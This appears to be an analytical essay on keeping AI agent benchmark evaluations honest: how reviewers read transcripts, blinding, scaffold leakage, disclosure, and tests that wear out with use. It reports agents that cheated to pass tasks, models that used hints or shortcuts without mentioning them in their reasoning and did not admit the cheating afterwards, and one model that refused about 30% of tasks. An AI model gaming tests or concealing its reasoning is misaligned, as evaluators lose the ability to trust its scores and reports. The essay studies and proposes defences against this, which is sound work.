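The human grades are also imperfect, because the graders could see the models' verdicts on the test transcripts, which probably made graders and models agree more often. But the models worked with general instructions and flagged nearly every transcript from CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark where looking for hidden information is part of the job. CAISI uses instructions written for each benchmark, which should avoid many such errors.

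The models did find real problems. One CORE-Bench task required the agent to run three programs and read the labels off the final chart. GPT-5.4 took the labels from the chart's source code. The human grader gave this the highest severity rating.

An evaluator who finds no faults needs to know whether they read enough transcripts. If 5% of transcripts contain a fault and the reviewer catches a fraction $a$ of faults, the chance of finding none in $n$ transcripts is $(1-0.05a)^n$. To bring this below 5%, a reviewer who catches 80% of faults must read about 75 transcripts, and one who catches half must read about 120. Mohl and colleagues get the same numbers. A sample of that size can't rule out rarer faults, such as the two tasks in 498 where CAISI caught o3 reading the repaired code.

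### Hiding the score from the reviewer

CAISI told its model reviewers whether each attempt had passed, while Jain's auditor at Cursor did not know. Knowing the result can affect how a reviewer interprets ambiguous evidence, such as an agent opening a web page about the library it is repairing. The reviewer may call this looking up the answer if the attempt passed, but harmless research if it failed. Retrieval will then seem more closely tied to success than it is. Nobody appears to have run the same transcript reviewers with and without the scores, so the size of this bias is unknown.

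CAISI made this choice because its reviewers had trouble telling from the transcript whether the agent had succeeded, and it wanted them to mark cheating that had led to a success. Splitting the review into two passes would meet both needs. In the first, the reviewer would decide without seeing the score whether the agent obtained solution information. After that verdict is recorded, a reviewer would use the score in the second pass to judge whether any success depended on that information.

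Reviewers need the intended solution to recognise a copied fix, and CAISI found that its reviewers were more reliable when they had it. But a careful reviewer can use it to guess whether the attempt passed, and many transcripts end with the agent's own test results, so the blinding will never be complete. Hiding which scaffold the agent used is harder still, because the suspect text is in the prompt. One reviewer could check the prompts while another reads only what the agent did.

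Terminal-Bench's AI judge reads only passing attempts, so blinding it to the results would make no difference. Checking only those attempts is enough to police a leaderboard, since failed attempts earn no points. Estimating how much retrieval helps would also require reading the failed attempts, to find out how often agents retrieved a solution and still failed.

### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

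A transcript records the files an agent opened and the pages it fetched. It is much weaker evidence of which information the agent used, even when it includes the model's written reasoning.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the models switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. In a second experiment, they trained models on tasks with a planted shortcut. The models learned to use it almost every time, but in five of six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

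Those models are old, and a multiple-choice question does not force a model to write down its reasoning. An agent that has to plan a long task might reveal more. But AISI's results from July 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In its hacking tests, newer models often cheated without discussing the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides when to reason in writing, rarely wrote any reasoning for the step where it cheated. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

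Prasad and colleagues found signs of awareness far more often in their tests with planted shortcuts, so the rate depends on the task and on what counts as a sign. But an evaluator can't assume that an agent ignored a hint because its transcript doesn't mention it. Checking the reasoning for contradictions does not solve this. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a reviewer that compares a model's reasoning with its final answer and deliberately makes no claims about the model's internal processes. A model that followed a hint and then wrote a coherent argument for the same answer would count as consistent.

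This limit is a particular problem for scaffold leakage. The transcript records the command an agent runs to download a fix, but an agent can use a hint in its opening prompt, such as "the tests include a December loan", without doing anything unusual. The reviewer will see the hint and see the agent try a December date, but can't tell whether the agent would have tried it anyway. The only way to find out is to compare runs with and without the hint.

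### What evaluators disclose

Terminal-Bench now requires transcripts for every passing attempt. Its maintainers said they would publish their AI judge so that developers could check entries before submitting them, and developers may challenge its verdicts. A dishonest developer could use the published judge to practise avoiding detection, but outsiders can still search the transcripts. This has already worked for SWE-bench, whose maintainers had published the logs of leaderboard entries, so users could check which ones had exploited the repository history.

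For the same reason, CAISI recommends sharing transcripts, or at least those from a representative subset of tasks if the rest must stay hidden. It also asks benchmark developers to specify what agents may use, such as the internet, and advises evaluators to publish their settings and review method.

Published papers fall far short of this. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve well-known benchmark papers 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five kinds of disclosure: the exact benchmark version, the scaffold, the model settings, the cost and the causes of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, while the four on older question-and-answer or coding tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of its runs or gave a fingerprint of the agents' environment.

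One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, and another might have scored some items differently. For example, the original SWE-bench paper received zero for its scaffold because it tested models directly with a prompt, without an agent, but another auditor might have marked the item as not applicable. The audit also measures only whether a paper discloses the information. A paper could score 1.0 while disclosing a scaffold full of test answers, though readers could then find them.

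Official guidance is still developing. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark evaluations. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers agents as well as language models and was open for comment until the end of March. The NAAIMES guide still linked to the draft in July. NIST's newer draft, open for comment until February 2027, deals with how much AI systems improve what people can do. The NAAIMES guide comes closest to blinding the builder, with its rule that evaluators should not look at the final test items while tuning.

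### Tests that outsiders cannot inspect

Keeping tasks private also makes their defects harder to find, because fewer people can check them. If a quarter of public benchmark tasks have major defects, there is no reason to expect private ones to be better. CAISI uses a partly private version of CVE-Bench, and its own review found several tasks that models had passed without exploiting the intended vulnerability.

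An evaluator can let outside auditors inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and can publish the whole set after retiring it. Readers can then use the fingerprint deposited before the test to verify that these were the tasks the agents faced. Until publication, they have to trust the evaluator and the auditors.

Government bodies may be well placed to earn that trust. NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation programme tests models on data their developers have not seen. Defense One (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the first tests involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme does not yet cover agents.

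### Tests that wear out

Each use of a hidden test gives something away. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every task in the prompts, and only a contract prevents it from keeping them. Results give away information too. For a test of 200 tasks, a list of passes and failures contains up to 200 bits, or answers to 200 yes-or-no questions. A total score has 201 possible values, so it contains at most

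$$\log_2 201 \approx 7.7 \text{ bits}$$

Rounding the score to the nearest five points leaves 21 possible values, so each score reveals at most 4.4 bits. Information accumulates across submissions, however, and thirty exact totals could in theory reveal as much as one full list. Real builders would extract far less because they can't make each submission as informative as possible, though an AI builder with unlimited attempts might come closer. The evaluator can limit submissions, report only rounded totals and keep one set of tasks for a single final test. Replacing overused tasks costs money, and the new ones must match the old in difficulty to keep scores comparable.

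### Scaffolds that undersell the model

A builder who has never seen the test may produce a scaffold that suits it badly. The AISI post *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that adapting an agent to a particular use can improve its performance, and that a pass rate alone does not show how much more an engineer could get out of the model. Underestimating a model in this way matters most in safety testing.

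Much of this drawback comes from hiding too much. The builder must not know the test items, but can know what kind of tasks they are, which tools are available, how long a run may take and what form the answer must have. The builder can then tune the scaffold on a large set of practice tasks from the same field. If the practice tasks are few or unlike the test, the objection still holds, and the score may reflect the practice set as much as the model.

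Transcripts can reveal some of the underselling. Mohl and colleagues mention an AISI audit of 6,390 transcripts in which one model had used the submission tool to refuse about 30% of the tasks. The refusals were counted as failures in its pass rate, although the model had never attempted those tasks. Garbled tool calls and runs that hit the time limit are also warning signs, and the builder can fix their causes on the practice tasks without seeing the test.

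A safety tester may still want a second scaffold, built by a team that has seen everything and tries as hard as it can. The tester should report its score alongside the blinded one. If the unblinded scaffold does much better, the tester can run both on fresh tasks to find out whether the second team brought out more of the model's ability or gave it the answers.
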